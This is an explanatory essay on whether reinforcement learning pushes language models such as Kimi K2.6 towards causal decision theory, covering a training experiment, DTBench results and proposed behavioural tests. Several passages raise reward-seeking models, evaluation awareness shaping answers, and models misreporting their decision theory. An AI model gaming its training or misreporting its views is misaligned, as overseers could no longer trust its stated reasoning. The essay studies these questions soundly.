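In the discussion under the note, a commenter who thought that PPO produces EDT linked to a paper by Oesterheld in support. Another commenter replied that the paper seemed to describe reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI evaluator supplies the reward, rather than training on the outcomes of a game. The evaluator might expect an agent that has one-boxed to do well, and if that expectation is the reward, the agent will learn to one-box. The first commenter answered that this works consistently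 only if the evaluator isn't much dumber than the agent, but agreed that training on the payoff matrix leads to CDT.

The point about a dumber evaluator is only partly right. A crude filter that rewards the words "one box" could train one-boxing on familiar puzzles. A capable judge matters more when the correlation is hard to spot. For example, even a judge that uses EDT may give slashing prices a higher score if it doesn't realise that the two vendors run on the same weights and so treats their choices as independent.

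### What the model leaves out

Oesterheld's results cover single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world. They describe what the agent would choose once it understood how the overseer scores, but they don't show that training would lead it to that choice. This limitation matters little when the overseer sees only the action, because the agent can then find the top-scoring action by trial and error. It matters more when she sees the payoff, because the choice then depends on the agent's own decision theory, and Oesterheld leaves open which theory, if any, describes current reinforcement learning algorithms. The convergence theorem for value learners partly answers that question.

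The proofs also leave out correlations that don't come from causes. Two copies of a deterministic program give the same output even if the agent knows their source code, and standard causal graphs can't represent this. Oesterheld suggests adding a node for the output of the shared algorithm, and he expects the results to carry over. Copies of a language model that sample their answers separately are easier to represent in these graphs, since their shared weights are an ordinary common cause.

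He allows the single decision to be a choice of policy, which covers some longer tasks, but doesn't work out how his results extend to sequences of decisions. This could matter for AI agents that work for hours. A judge who scores such an agent step by step may see the outcomes of early steps before scoring later ones. The judge's view of decision theory would then affect the score much less for a choice whose outcome the judge has already seen than for one whose outcome stays hidden.

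## Whether the trained disposition spreads in language models

Training on the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma teaches a model to defect in that game, but the effect on its behavior elsewhere is less clear. It might only learn to undercut its copy in market-stall puzzles, or it might also start taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and telling people that CDT is correct. Caspar Oesterheld and others raised this question in 2024, and *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* tests it on Kimi K2.6. After training, the model favored CDT more outside the training games, though the change was partial and depended on how questions were worded.

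### The training games

The experiment used 32 prompts, each a single prisoner's dilemma between the model and another instance with the same weights and the same prompt. None contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate", "defect", "twin" or "Newcomb". Some described a situation, such as two boats fishing the same lake or two ministries setting their arsenal budgets. Others had no story. In one, the model wrote a haiku and cooperated by mentioning a river. In another, it named a number and cooperated by choosing a prime. Kimi still reliably recognised the prisoner's dilemma.

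At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, which were scored against each other as described earlier. Training ran until it converged, after 70 steps and about 36,000 answers. It changed only a rank-32 adapter, a small set of weights added to the model's original ones.

Half the prompts used the earlier payoffs, in which defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points. The other half raised this to 10, which makes defection harder to interpret. EDT then recommends cooperating only if the copy makes the same choice with probability above 11/12, up from 3/4. Full cooperation is also no longer the copies' best shared policy. If each cooperates with probability p, each earns 9p − 8p² on average, which is highest at p = 9/16. So even an agent that chose the best policy for all its copies would defect in about 44% of those games.

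Four of the 32 prompts also state that the model's choice has no direct effect on the other player's. This is true, but it gives the model the first premise of the causal argument.

### How the reasoning changed

The Kimi note includes three answers to the market-stall prompt, from steps 1, 35 and 70. In the step 1 answer, the model ended by holding its price, mainly on the grounds that two identical instances would give the same output. The reasoning also included the claim that puzzles about copies are usually designed to elicit cooperation, which is a guess about the prompt's author and has little to do with decision theory.

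At step 35 the model still held its price. It mentioned CDT by name and rejected the causal argument because neither copy can switch alone if the two match perfectly.

At step 70 the model slashed its price. It wrote out the payoffs and concluded that slashing was better whatever the other vendor did. It reasoned that holding would make sense only if its choice could influence the other vendor, and that this was impossible because they moved simultaneously.

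The trained model wrote that the other vendor was an identical copy, so both would recognise the dominant choice and slash. At step 1, the model had given the same symmetry as a reason to hold.

This counts against one fairly innocent explanation of the change, that training simply lowered the model's estimate of how often the copies' outputs match. The earlier answers relied on an almost perfect match, which is wrong when each answer involves separate random draws. But the final answer treats the match as irrelevant, whatever its rate, as CDT does. This is only one sample from one prompt, though, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what determined its choice.

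### Changes outside the games

The Kimi note asked the model for its favourite decision theory. Over 1,000 samples, it named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. If each version of the model answered 1,000 times, the reported p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁸ suggests a rise from about 10% to about a third, so CDT was probably still a minority answer. Among other theories, Kimi mostly favoured FDT and the closely related updateless decision theory, rather than EDT. In the training games, too, it usually justified cooperation by "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that identical reasoners should expect to choose alike.

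A second test used DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, 130 of them probe a model's attitudes and the rest have objectively correct answers. An answer to an attitude question can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. The table shows the answers that switched between EDT only and CDT only.

| Type of question | From EDT to CDT | From CDT to EDT |
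|---|---|---|
| Several parties | 8 | 0 |
| A predictor | 7 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 |
| Abstract | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 2 |

One more answer, about a predictor, went from agreeing with neither theory to agreeing only with CDT. The net shift of 22 answers is about 32% of the questions on which the original model had agreed only with EDT. Roughly two thirds of the answers to those questions did not change.

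The predictor questions are the best evidence that the disposition spread, because no training game included a predictor. The twin dilemma is a form of Newcomb's problem, so questions about copies and predictors are mathematically close, but they describe quite different situations. A model that had only memorised its training prompts would not be expected to change its answers to the predictor questions.

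The evidence on abstract questions is more mixed. On the benchmark, three abstract answers moved towards CDT and two moved away. The note's claim that the effect extends to abstract discussion therefore rests mainly on responses to the question about the model's favourite theory.

The benchmark appears to score one sampled answer per question, so some of the switches could be due to chance, though chance alone should move about as many answers in each direction. The model didn't seem to get worse at decision theory. It still got just under 90% of the capability questions right, and any decline was hard to distinguish from noise.

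### The questions about LessWrong

One attitude question states that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing on the internet forum LessWrong in a 2013 survey, and asks whether, given this information, the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. The Kimi note sampled about 1,000 answers to this question from each version of the model and added some related questions.

| Question and answer | Before training | After training |
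|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma? Yes | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in it? Yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Given the LessWrong survey, EDT or CDT? CDT | 118 of 997 (11.8%) | 253 of 998 (25.4%) |
| Are LessWrong users systematically overconfident? Yes | 80 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

The survey question also shows that a single sample can miss a change. The rate of CDT answers more than doubled, but the benchmark recorded no change because the first sample after training still gave the EDT answer.

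The first two rows are hard to reconcile if the trained model holds one settled view. Most of LessWrong recommends cooperating with a twin. A model that considers this irrational should say that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour, but the trained model never did. When the question mentioned the forum, the model seemed to reason its way to agreeing that cooperation is rational, so a small change in context was enough to reverse what it had learned.

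In an earlier training run, an answer in favour of CDT dismissed LessWrong's users as amateurs. The original model wrote similar things when it argued for CDT, and one of its answers blamed the forum's preference for one-boxing on a cult of personality around Eliezer Yudkowsky. Just over half of the original model's CDT answers used a hostile term from a list of 25, compared with just over a third after training. The model probably disparages LessWrong more often after training mainly because it argues for CDT more often.

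### What the model may have learned

One explanation is that the model learned to reason causally. Training reinforces arguments along with the choices they lead to, so arguments about what an action can influence became more likely and then appeared in other contexts. The final market-stall answer and the answers to the predictor questions both fit this account.

The model might instead have learned a narrower habit of writing out a payoff table and taking the option that is better in every column, without considering causation. This would explain most of the results equally well, since it leads to both two-boxing and defection. It doesn't explain the answer to the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if both hunt the stag but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, so neither option is better in every column. A general habit of choosing the less cooperative option would also explain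 the stag hunt, but three answers are too few to decide between these explanations.

Two further games could separate these possibilities. In one, the prompt says that each player receives the sum of both payoffs. In the other, the second vendor sees the first vendor's price card and always copies it, and the model goes first. Slashing still looks better in every column of the second game's table, but holding causes the other vendor to hold. With the original payoffs, where defecting against a cooperator earns 2, the predictions are:

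| Game | Causal reasoning | Taking the dominant option | Undercutting the other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin dilemma | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Twin dilemma with summed payoffs | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Second player copies the first | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

The Kimi note doesn't report tests of this kind, so its results can't tell us which of the three the model learned.

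Another explanation is that the model learned to defect and picked up CDT by association. One commenter on the note, who generally prefers theories like FDT, thought that FDT should probably recommend defecting in this set-up too. A possible reason is that training reinforces an answer only if it scores above its group's average, and a cooperating answer never does. An agent that cared only about being reinforced would therefore gain nothing from mutual cooperation, even under FDT. The commenter still expected a shift towards CDT, because the simplest argument for defecting comes from CDT and people generally associate defecting with it.

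Another commenter suggested repeating the experiment with a prompt that fully explains how training turns scores into updates, which could test the association account. The model would then have a reason to defect that doesn't depend on CDT. If its sympathy for CDT rose just as much, learning to defect would seem enough to cause the shift. Otherwise, the causal arguments that training reinforced were probably responsible.

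The last explanation is a shift in persona. The commenter who suspected that models' answers match what users want to hear also objected that a language model can produce characters who favour any decision theory, so it makes little sense to attribute one to the model as a whole. Naming LessWrong in the question changed the answer, which gives this objection some support. But each question was worded the same way before and after training, so a persona shift can explain the difference only if training changed the model's guesses about the user or which character answers.

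A control would help with all of these. The note compares the trained model only with the original, and the fall from 80 to 58 on overconfidence suggests that training also shifted answers that have little to do with decision theory. The control could train two models only on the prompts where defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points, rewarding one as before and the other with the sum of both players' points. Both would see the same payoffs in the prompts, but the second would learn to cooperate and would have to ignore the causal argument for defecting. (The prompts where defecting earns 10 wouldn't work, because there the sum is highest when only one player defects.) One participant in the discussion expected training against defection to push models away from CDT and towards FDT or EDT, by the same mechanism in reverse. If the second model also moved towards CDT, the association with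 defection couldn't be the cause.

### Would a reward-seeker become a causal decision theorist?

A separate argument for expecting CDT-like behavior is based on the model's goal. According to the Kimi note, Alex Mallen argued in 2026 that reward-seekers, models that aim to score well in training, are likely to behave broadly as CDT recommends if they are trained in Newcomb-like settings.

The note gives only the conclusion, but the calculations for policy-gradient training suggest how the argument could go. Suppose a model sometimes estimates its score causally and sometimes evidentially. In the twin dilemma, it defects when it reasons causally, and cooperates when it reasons evidentially and thinks the copies match closely enough. The defecting answers score above the group's average, so training makes causal estimates more common. The aim of scoring well applies to any task, so the model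 would estimate its score in the same way on problems it had never seen, whereas a simple habit of cutting prices wouldn't carry over.

This requires enough training episodes in which the two estimates lead to different choices, which ordinary programming problems don't provide.

It also requires that training produce reward-seekers, which it may not. An update strengthens whatever led to a high-scoring answer, whether that was a wish to score well, a habit or a preference for dominance arguments. In the three market-stall transcripts, the model writes about the points in the game and the required answer format but never mentions training. This is weak evidence against reward-seeking, because a model could seek reward without writing about it, and this model's guess about what such puzzles are designed to elicit is at least close to reward-seeking.

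The reward-seeker argument is about behaviour, but the Kimi results outside the games are mostly about the model's advice and opinions. A reward-seeker asked for its favourite decision theory would give the answer it expected to score best, so it could defect against every copy it met and still name FDT if it thought the grader would reward that answer. One commenter who accepted the theory about behaviour said they wouldn't have expected it to transfer to endorsing CDT in the abstract. These results therefore do little to confirm the reward-seeker argument. They fit better with reinforced reasoning or learned associations, neither of which requires the model to seek reward.

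A model could also reason differently once deployed. Usually nobody is scoring its answers then, so a reward-seeker has to either act as if it might still be in training or fall back on some other aim. In the first case it would presumably keep choosing causally, but in the second the argument no longer predicts its choices. A commenter wondered whether a model that learned how it had been trained would consider the training an illegitimate influence on its preferences and move back from CDT. That would be easy to test on the trained version of Kimi by describing the experiment in the prompt.

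The reward-seeker argument also has to be consistent with the finding that stronger models have so far been less sympathetic to CDT. One of DTBench's developers takes this finding as evidence that AI companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant multi-agent training. This seems plausible, since the theories recommend the same answers on most tasks. Another participant suspected that companies' actual training might push models towards FDT, by accident or on purpose. A third suggested that models might learn to misreport their decision theory, and wanted a benchmark of their choices instead of their opinions.

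### From the experiment to production training

The Kimi note claims only to have shown that the effect is possible. According to the note, companies are very unlikely to train production models on games this close to the twin dilemma, and the experiment's design choices made the effect as easy as possible to observe. The note gives no overall estimate of how large the effect might be in production. An earlier run produced broadly similar results, but it adds little evidence because it used the same model and its environments changed during training.

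A realistic multi-agent task might involve far more training than this experiment did, but the push towards causal reasoning would probably be weaker and noisier, because success would depend mostly on doing the task well. More capable models might also notice more often that they are dealing with copies. These considerations conflict, and nobody can weigh them properly without training models on such tasks.

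Other training might easily override the effect. The note proposes a contest in which one team builds realistic training that makes models sympathetic to CDT and another team tries to prevent this. A simple defence is to teach the model to work out which policy it would want all its instances in the same position to follow, and then follow it. With the original payoffs, that policy is always to cooperate, so the model gives no defecting answers for training to reinforce.

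The note says that this would be enough to defeat its own set-up, but its algebra supports this only for the prompts where defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points. Where it earns 10, the best shared policy still defects in about 44% of games, and training reinforces those answers because they score above their group's average. The note discusses the same problem for a payoff of 4, where the best policy cooperates 75% of the time, and suggests giving the model an outside source of randomness, such as a random number tool. This would help only if the model always followed the draw. If it sometimes defected after drawing "cooperate", those answers would outscore the ones that followed the draw, and training would reinforce them too.

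The opposite approach, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model to reason according to CDT in the training games. The model would then learn to defect when instructed to, and the habit might not carry over once the instruction is gone. According to the note, this could backfire, because the instruction might produce enough defection for training to amplify, and the habit might still spread beyond the games.

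## How to tell which decision theory a model follows

The trained version of Kimi K2.6 defects against copies of itself, as causal decision theory (CDT) recommends. This alone doesn't show that it follows CDT because, according to the tickle defence, an agent that follows evidential decision theory will also defect if it already knows how inclined it is to cooperate.

Philosophers developed this defence for the smoking lesion problem. If the lesion works by producing a craving, or "tickle", then a person who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so EDT permits her to smoke. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate corresponds to the craving.

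### How unsure the agent has to be

A footnote to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* gives an exact rule. Suppose a model cooperates with probability p but doesn't know p, and its average guess is m. Let x be the probability that the copy cooperates if the model does, and y the probability that the copy cooperates if the model defects. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 2x − 1 and defecting is worth 2y, so EDT recommends cooperating when x − y is more than one half. The gap works out as:

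x − y = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

The denominator is the variance of a single move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The numerator is the part of that variance that comes from not knowing p, and the rest is the randomness that would remain if p were known. So EDT recommends cooperating only if the model's uncertainty about its own rate explains more than half the variance of its move.

| Belief about p | Share explained | x | y | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | EDT recommends |
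|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly ½ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | Defecting |
| Uniform: every value equally likely | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Defecting |
| Jeffreys prior | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Neither (a tie) |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Cooperating |

The Jeffreys prior is a standard starting belief in statistics for someone who knows nothing about a rate. It is U-shaped, so it gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1.

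An EDT agent that starts with any belief in the beta family, which includes the uniform and Jeffreys priors, will defect after seeing just one of its own past moves in the same game. In this family, the share explained is 1/(a + b + 1), where a and b are positive numbers. Each past move the agent sees adds 1 to a + b, so after one move a + b is above 1 and the share is below one half, which is too low for the agent to cooperate.

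The threshold is higher on the Kimi prompts where defecting against a cooperator earns 10, and it also depends on m. The share explained has to exceed 64% if the model's estimate of its own cooperation rate is about 0.1, 83% if it is 0.5, and 89% if it is 0.9.

A model may not be able to tell by introspection how often it makes a given choice. The Kimi note compares this to guessing how often you play paper in rock-paper-scissors. But a developer can measure the rate by running the prompt a few hundred times, and a model that had read the results could use the tickle defence.

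CDT therefore recommends defection, and so does EDT under many reasonable beliefs. Cooperation is better evidence because it counts against CDT, but it has other possible explanations. A model that cooperates gives up one point and gives its copy two, so a causal reasoner that values each of its copy's points more than half as much as its own will cooperate out of generosity.

### Whether the algorithm itself is causal or evidential

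Readers of the Kimi note had the same problem classifying the training algorithm. One thought that PPO produces EDT agents. Another answered that it produces CDT agents, because it compares samples that share a value of p. The first replied that EDT would also defect, because the comparison holds p fixed and so gives an evidential reasoner the tickle defence. Both now expected the same behaviour from PPO, and the second suggested that the remaining disagreement might be about words. They asked for a game in which PPO departs from CDT towards EDT.

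One proposal in the discussion was to show the model a random string before the prediction in each run, so that p, the predicted probability of one-boxing, differs between runs. Suppose half the strings lead the model to one-box 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the reward is 10p, minus 1 if the model takes one box. Across all runs, one-boxers average 7.2 and two-boxers 1.8. Someone who saw only those averages would take one box. But if the network can set its probability for each string separately, only runs with a given string affect the probability for that string, and within those runs one-boxing lowers the reward by 1. A reply along these lines concluded that REINFORCE would still behave like CDT.

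Copies that share their random numbers are a better example. In that game, even given the exact value of p, a model's own move reveals its copy's, so EDT recommends cooperating while CDT still recommends defecting. Policy-gradient training pushes towards cooperation, as the comparison of training set-ups showed. The method in effect estimates E[R | a, π], the average reward among samples that took action a at the current weights. That is EDT's formula for an agent that knows its own policy, and it matches CDT's only when the policy is the only link between the action and the copy.

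The dispute is therefore about more than wording. "EDT with a tickle defence" describes policy-gradient methods in both kinds of game, while "CDT" describes them only when the copies draw separately. But separate draws are the normal case for language models, and in that case the two labels predict the same choices.

Nobody can infer a model's decision theory from its moves without some idea of what it wants. In the Kimi training, for example, FDT recommends cooperating on the original payoffs if the agent wants points. If the agent only wants training to reinforce its answers, FDT has no preference, because scores relative to the group's average add up to zero under any shared policy. Neither case supports the view of several readers that FDT would recommend defecting, but in the second, defection would be unsurprising even from an FDT agent.

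### Asking with multiple-choice questions

Asking the model avoids some of these difficulties. DTBench, the benchmark from the Kimi experiment, comes from a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released in 2024. It has 407 capability questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given scenario, and 130 attitude questions, such as what the agent should do. According to Epoch AI, random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Emery Cooper independently checked every capability question, and they expect a model that answered them all correctly to score at or very near 100%.

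Some attitude questions don't mention decision theory. An example is whether to vote in an election. Voting might be labeled the EDT answer, because one person's vote is evidence about how similar people will vote, and staying home the CDT answer. Readers of the Kimi note disagreed about these labels, which depend on details that a short question may leave out. One argued that EDT wouldn't recommend voting to someone who has seen the polls, since the polls already contain most of the evidence her vote would provide. Another said that an altruist in a swing state should vote on ordinary causal grounds.

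Other attitude questions measure something besides decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that the program its user wrote will train an agent whose behaviour fits CDT better than EDT, and the model being tested must say whether the assistant has to warn her. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but a model could easily give it because it thinks an assistant's duties are limited.

Cooper reviewed the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, did not fully agree with EDT. After he excluded 16 confounded questions, 17 remained. On 13 of these, EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all recommend the same answer, so the model departed from all three. On only two does ordinary EDT differ from both FDT and updateless EDT. If the run covered all 130 questions, Opus 4.7 consistently gave the EDT answer on about three quarters of them. Judging by the size of its shift, Kimi K2.6 gave an answer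 that fitted only EDT on slightly more than half the questions before its training. That is a lower starting level, but the two figures were counted differently, so the comparison is rough.

### Capability and attitude

The 2024 study found that models which answered more capability questions correctly also gave more EDT answers to the attitude questions. The benchmark's developers tested whether this could be because all models lean equally towards EDT but weaker ones make more mistakes in working out which answer fits it. They used groups of questions about the same scenario, and general capability still predicted a model's attitude after they accounted for how well it understood that scenario. Such mistakes are therefore at most part of the explanation.

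Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the same link among Anthropic's recent models. It also reports that both scores rise when a given model uses more computation to think before it answers. The model's weights stay the same, so differences in training data can't explain why it agrees with EDT more when it thinks for longer, although longer thinking also gives it more opportunity to recall what it has read.

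The benchmark's developers have since found a correlation of 0.8 between capability and EDT answers across all the models they compared. The correlation is 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts these answers as well as capability does, so anything else that changed steadily over those years could explain the correlation there.

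As of August 2026, Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the capability questions correctly. If the top models' attitudes keep changing, these questions will be too easy to show whether better understanding is the cause.

### EDT or FDT

Most of the attitude questions can't distinguish EDT from FDT, because the two theories recommend the same answer. Anthropic looked for signs of the difference in Mythos 5's reasoning. At the highest effort setting, a majority of transcripts mentioned FDT by name. In 102 of them, the model worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend:

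- In 90, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the answer they shared.
- In 12, it concluded that FDT sided with CDT against EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10.

The model's choices matched the answers it attributed to FDT in 100 of 102 cases, while EDT could account for at most 92. Anthropic suggests that a trend towards FDT may describe its models better than a trend towards EDT. But Anthropic has no expert labels for FDT's answers, so the count depends on the model having identified them correctly.

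One of the 12 looks like XOR blackmail, a problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT. In this problem, a scandal would cost the agent $150 million. A perfect predictor sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying, to lose $100 million rather than $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. If one occurs 1% of the time, agents who would pay lose $100.5 million on average, and agents who would refuse lose $1.5 million. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

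Mythos 5 refused. It gave the argument about policies, then identified the paper the problem came from and the answer the paper defends. Its choice may therefore reflect its knowledge of the literature. Anthropic also notes that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, could have influenced the choice.

DTBench's developers want to add questions that measure updatelessness separately, though this isn't currently a priority. They are less interested in labels for FDT, because EDT and CDT are more clearly defined and they know of no case where FDT and an updateless version of EDT clearly differ in their recommendations. If no such case exists, a model's choices can't show which of those two theories it follows.

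### Asking directly

The informal survey of early 2026 asked seven chatbots for their "personal" answers. Four were American (Grok 4, Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and three were Chinese (Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max). All seven said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and all except Qwen, which declined to answer, said they would smoke in the smoking lesion problem. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, but an EDT agent with a tickle defence would give the same two answers if the predictor guesses the action itself.

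A more revealing follow-up question replaced the million dollars with $1,001, only a dollar more than the transparent box contains. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing then yields about $991 on average and two-boxing about $1,010. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend two-boxing at that accuracy, and EDT and FDT would favor one-boxing only if the predictor were right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. Grok calculated roughly the same two averages as DeepSeek but still took one box. Since none of the three theories recommends that choice, Grok's answer seems to come from a bias toward one-boxing.

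Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were even more consistent. In the Kimi note's test, they named FDT every time they were asked for the correct theory, and Fable often added that it prefers such theories more generally. But in another informal test, Fable took both boxes when asked in the usual way and one box when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think. A model that answers one wording consistently can therefore still change its answer when the wording changes.

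### Why stronger models don't sound causal

The models with the most reinforcement learning seem to disfavour CDT. One might expect the opposite if training pushes models towards defecting against their copies and this spreads to their opinions, as it partly did in Kimi. Participants in the discussion of the Kimi note proposed several explanations, which could all be true.

One of DTBench's developers says they built the benchmark partly to detect a shift towards CDT, but thinks companies don't yet do much of the training that might cause one. That would explain why models haven't moved towards CDT, but not why they have moved away from it.

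Training text is the most obvious source of that movement. Writers on LessWrong have argued for one-boxing at length, and developers who train on another company's outputs could pass on its models' opinions. Kimi often justifies cooperation by "superrationality", a term it may have learned from such writing. But training text alone can't explain why stronger models favour one-boxing, because it also includes the arguments of philosophers, who lean towards two-boxing. Stronger models may give more weight to LessWrong's arguments, or they may be better at predicting which answer the person asking would like.

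Team rewards are another possible cause. According to the discussion of the Kimi note, companies probably give every agent in a group the group's score when they train a model to work with subagents. One participant expected that training models not to defect would shift them towards EDT and FDT. But CDT also recommends cooperating when the score is shared, so the training would have to change models' opinions through loose association, and no experiment has yet shown that it does.

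The remaining possibility is that models choose differently from how they talk. Training on outcomes could make a model follow causal decision theory in its work, while its answers to philosophical questions still came from pretraining text and from training on how to talk to users. One participant predicted instead that frontier models would make FDT-like choices in real decision environments, consistent with what they say, and would do so more as they become more capable.

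The Kimi experiment suggests that a model's choices may be less consistent than its stated views. The experimenters chose training prompts on which the original model cooperated at different rates. The two payoff schemes may explain some of that variation. But if the rate also differed between stories with the same payoffs, the model was responding to something besides the structure of the game, and asking which decision theory it favours wouldn't have revealed that.

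Most of the evidence on models' stated views can be explained by too little relevant training and by opinions the models absorbed from text, without assuming that they hide anything. It is much weaker evidence of how models act, because almost all of it consists of answers to questions about hypothetical cases.

### What a test of behaviour would need

A good behavioural test would set the model against real copies with something at stake. The tester also has to control what the model knows about itself. No single problem with two options can separate three theories, since at least two of them must agree, but a small set of games can:

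| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin dilemma, model thinks its rate is close to 0 or close to 1 | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Twin dilemma, model knows its rate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Twin dilemma, model knows its rate, copies share random numbers | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, already in town | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

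The twin dilemmas would be the easiest to run. A tester can measure how often the model cooperates, put that figure in the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the model then cooperates much less, it was probably treating its own move as evidence of its twin's. If it continues to cooperate, it may be choosing a policy for all its copies, as FDT recommends. A model that defected from the start could be following CDT. Defection in the game with shared random numbers would help to confirm this, because the tickle defence gives no reason to defect there.

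However, telling the model its rate changes the prompt, which could change the rate. The tester would have to find a figure that stays accurate after the model reads it, perhaps by trying several and measuring the rate each time.

To test whether a model cooperates out of generosity, the tester could replace the copy with an unrelated player who cooperates equally often and stands to gain just as much. A model that still cooperates is probably being kind or following a habit. A model that cooperates only with copies is either responding to the correlation between their choices or caring more about copies than about strangers. The game with a known rate can also help separate these last two explanations, because a model that is kind to copies has no reason to stop cooperating when it learns its own rate.

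It is hard to give a model real payoffs. Points in a prompt may not matter to the model, and training reward has real effects but changes the model during the test. A tester could instead have two copies of the model each work on a task with a limited budget of computing time, and let each copy give up one unit so that the other receives two. The copies would have to work for different users, because if they worked for the same user, both budgets would serve the same goal and CDT would recommend the transfer too.

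Testers also need to disguise the problems. Leaving out the usual vocabulary isn't enough, since Kimi recognised the prisoner's dilemma without it. Changing the numbers works better, as with the $1,001 box, because a model that repeats a remembered answer will then be wrong. A tester could embed such choices in long tasks and vary the payoffs so that cooperation is the better shared policy in some versions but not in others. A model that follows a theory should change its choice when the payoffs cross that theory's threshold, whatever the story. Finding where its choices change would take many samples for each version of the game.

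## Whether causal behaviour counts as misspecification

Suppose a tester established that a model does follow CDT. Whether that is a fault is a separate question. The argument for calling it one has three premises:

1. Reward-driven training produces agents that behave as CDT recommends.
2. CDT is not the correct theory of rational choice.
3. An agent that follows an incorrect theory fails at goals its designer meant it to achieve.

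The conclusion that training has specified the wrong agent can rest on several standards, and an agent can meet one while failing another. A designer might mean that a different agent would have earned more reward on average. A philosopher might mean that the agent chooses irrationally, however much reward it earns. The designer might also mean that she wouldn't want such an agent after thinking about where it will work and whom it will affect.

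The premise about training is true when predictors respond to the agent's probabilities and training scores single actions, but false when copies share their random numbers. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the shared-numbers case to argue that the link between reinforcement learning and CDT isn't fundamental, because it depends on sampled actions being uncorrelated with the environment. The same reader imagines a model that concludes it should follow FDT once deployed, reasoning that its actions then carry evidence. Deployment alone wouldn't supply that evidence, since deployed copies usually draw their random numbers separately too, but the convergence results don't rule out such a switch.

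The premise about failure doesn't follow from the one about the correct theory. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* calls it standard lore among decision theorists that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. If that is right, an agent with the correct theory can still do worse than its designer wants. An agent with an incorrect theory may also never fail, if it never meets a predictor or a copy of itself. To show that her agent fails, a designer has to look at the results it gets, and then she no longer needs the premise about the correct theory.

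### The designer's average reward

The self-driving car in Bell and colleagues' example can fall short on average reward whichever side one takes on Newcomb's problem. The maker's daily comparisons favour careful driving, but other drivers cut in once they know the cars are careful. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people bullying timid autonomous cars on real roads.

Suppose the maker scores each journey for speed and safety, and the fleet drives carefully on a share c of its journeys. A careful journey scores 10 − 6c and an assertive one 8 − 6c, so careful driving scores 2 points more on any given day. But a fleet that always drives carefully averages 4, while one that always drives assertively averages 8. Training that compares journeys would favour careful driving and give up half the available score. The maker could discover this by comparing the records of two fleets.

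"Misspecification" usually refers to a reward that doesn't express what the designer wanted. Here the maker rewarded the right things, and the fault is in the learning method. She could fix it by comparing towns instead of journeys, as described earlier. She could also deduct 6 points from the reward for every careful journey to account for how other drivers respond. Assertive journeys would then score 4 points more than careful ones, which is the true difference between the two fleets. But she would need to know the size of this deduction, which she can't learn from the daily comparisons.

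Bell and colleagues think most real situations are only partly Newcomb-like. For example, most of what a self-driving car deals with responds to its actions, not its policy. Another of their examples is a recommendation system, where someone may avoid a cat video she would enjoy because she expects the system to fill her page with cat videos afterwards. By the standard of average reward, causal behaviour is a fault only where some other policy would earn more, and the size of the fault varies from case to case. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is also the best one, so there is no fault.

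### Why aren't causal decision theorists rich?

Whether CDT is the correct norm of rational choice is much harder to settle. The best-known argument against it is that its followers don't end up rich. The philosopher James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), makes both the argument and the reply easier to see. A psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. Refusing the $1,000 clearly won't change your balance, yet most people who refuse are millionaires and most who accept are not.

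David Lewis replied in 1981 that the riches were reserved for people who choose irrationally. Joyce similarly answers that CDT makes the best of the situation you are in.

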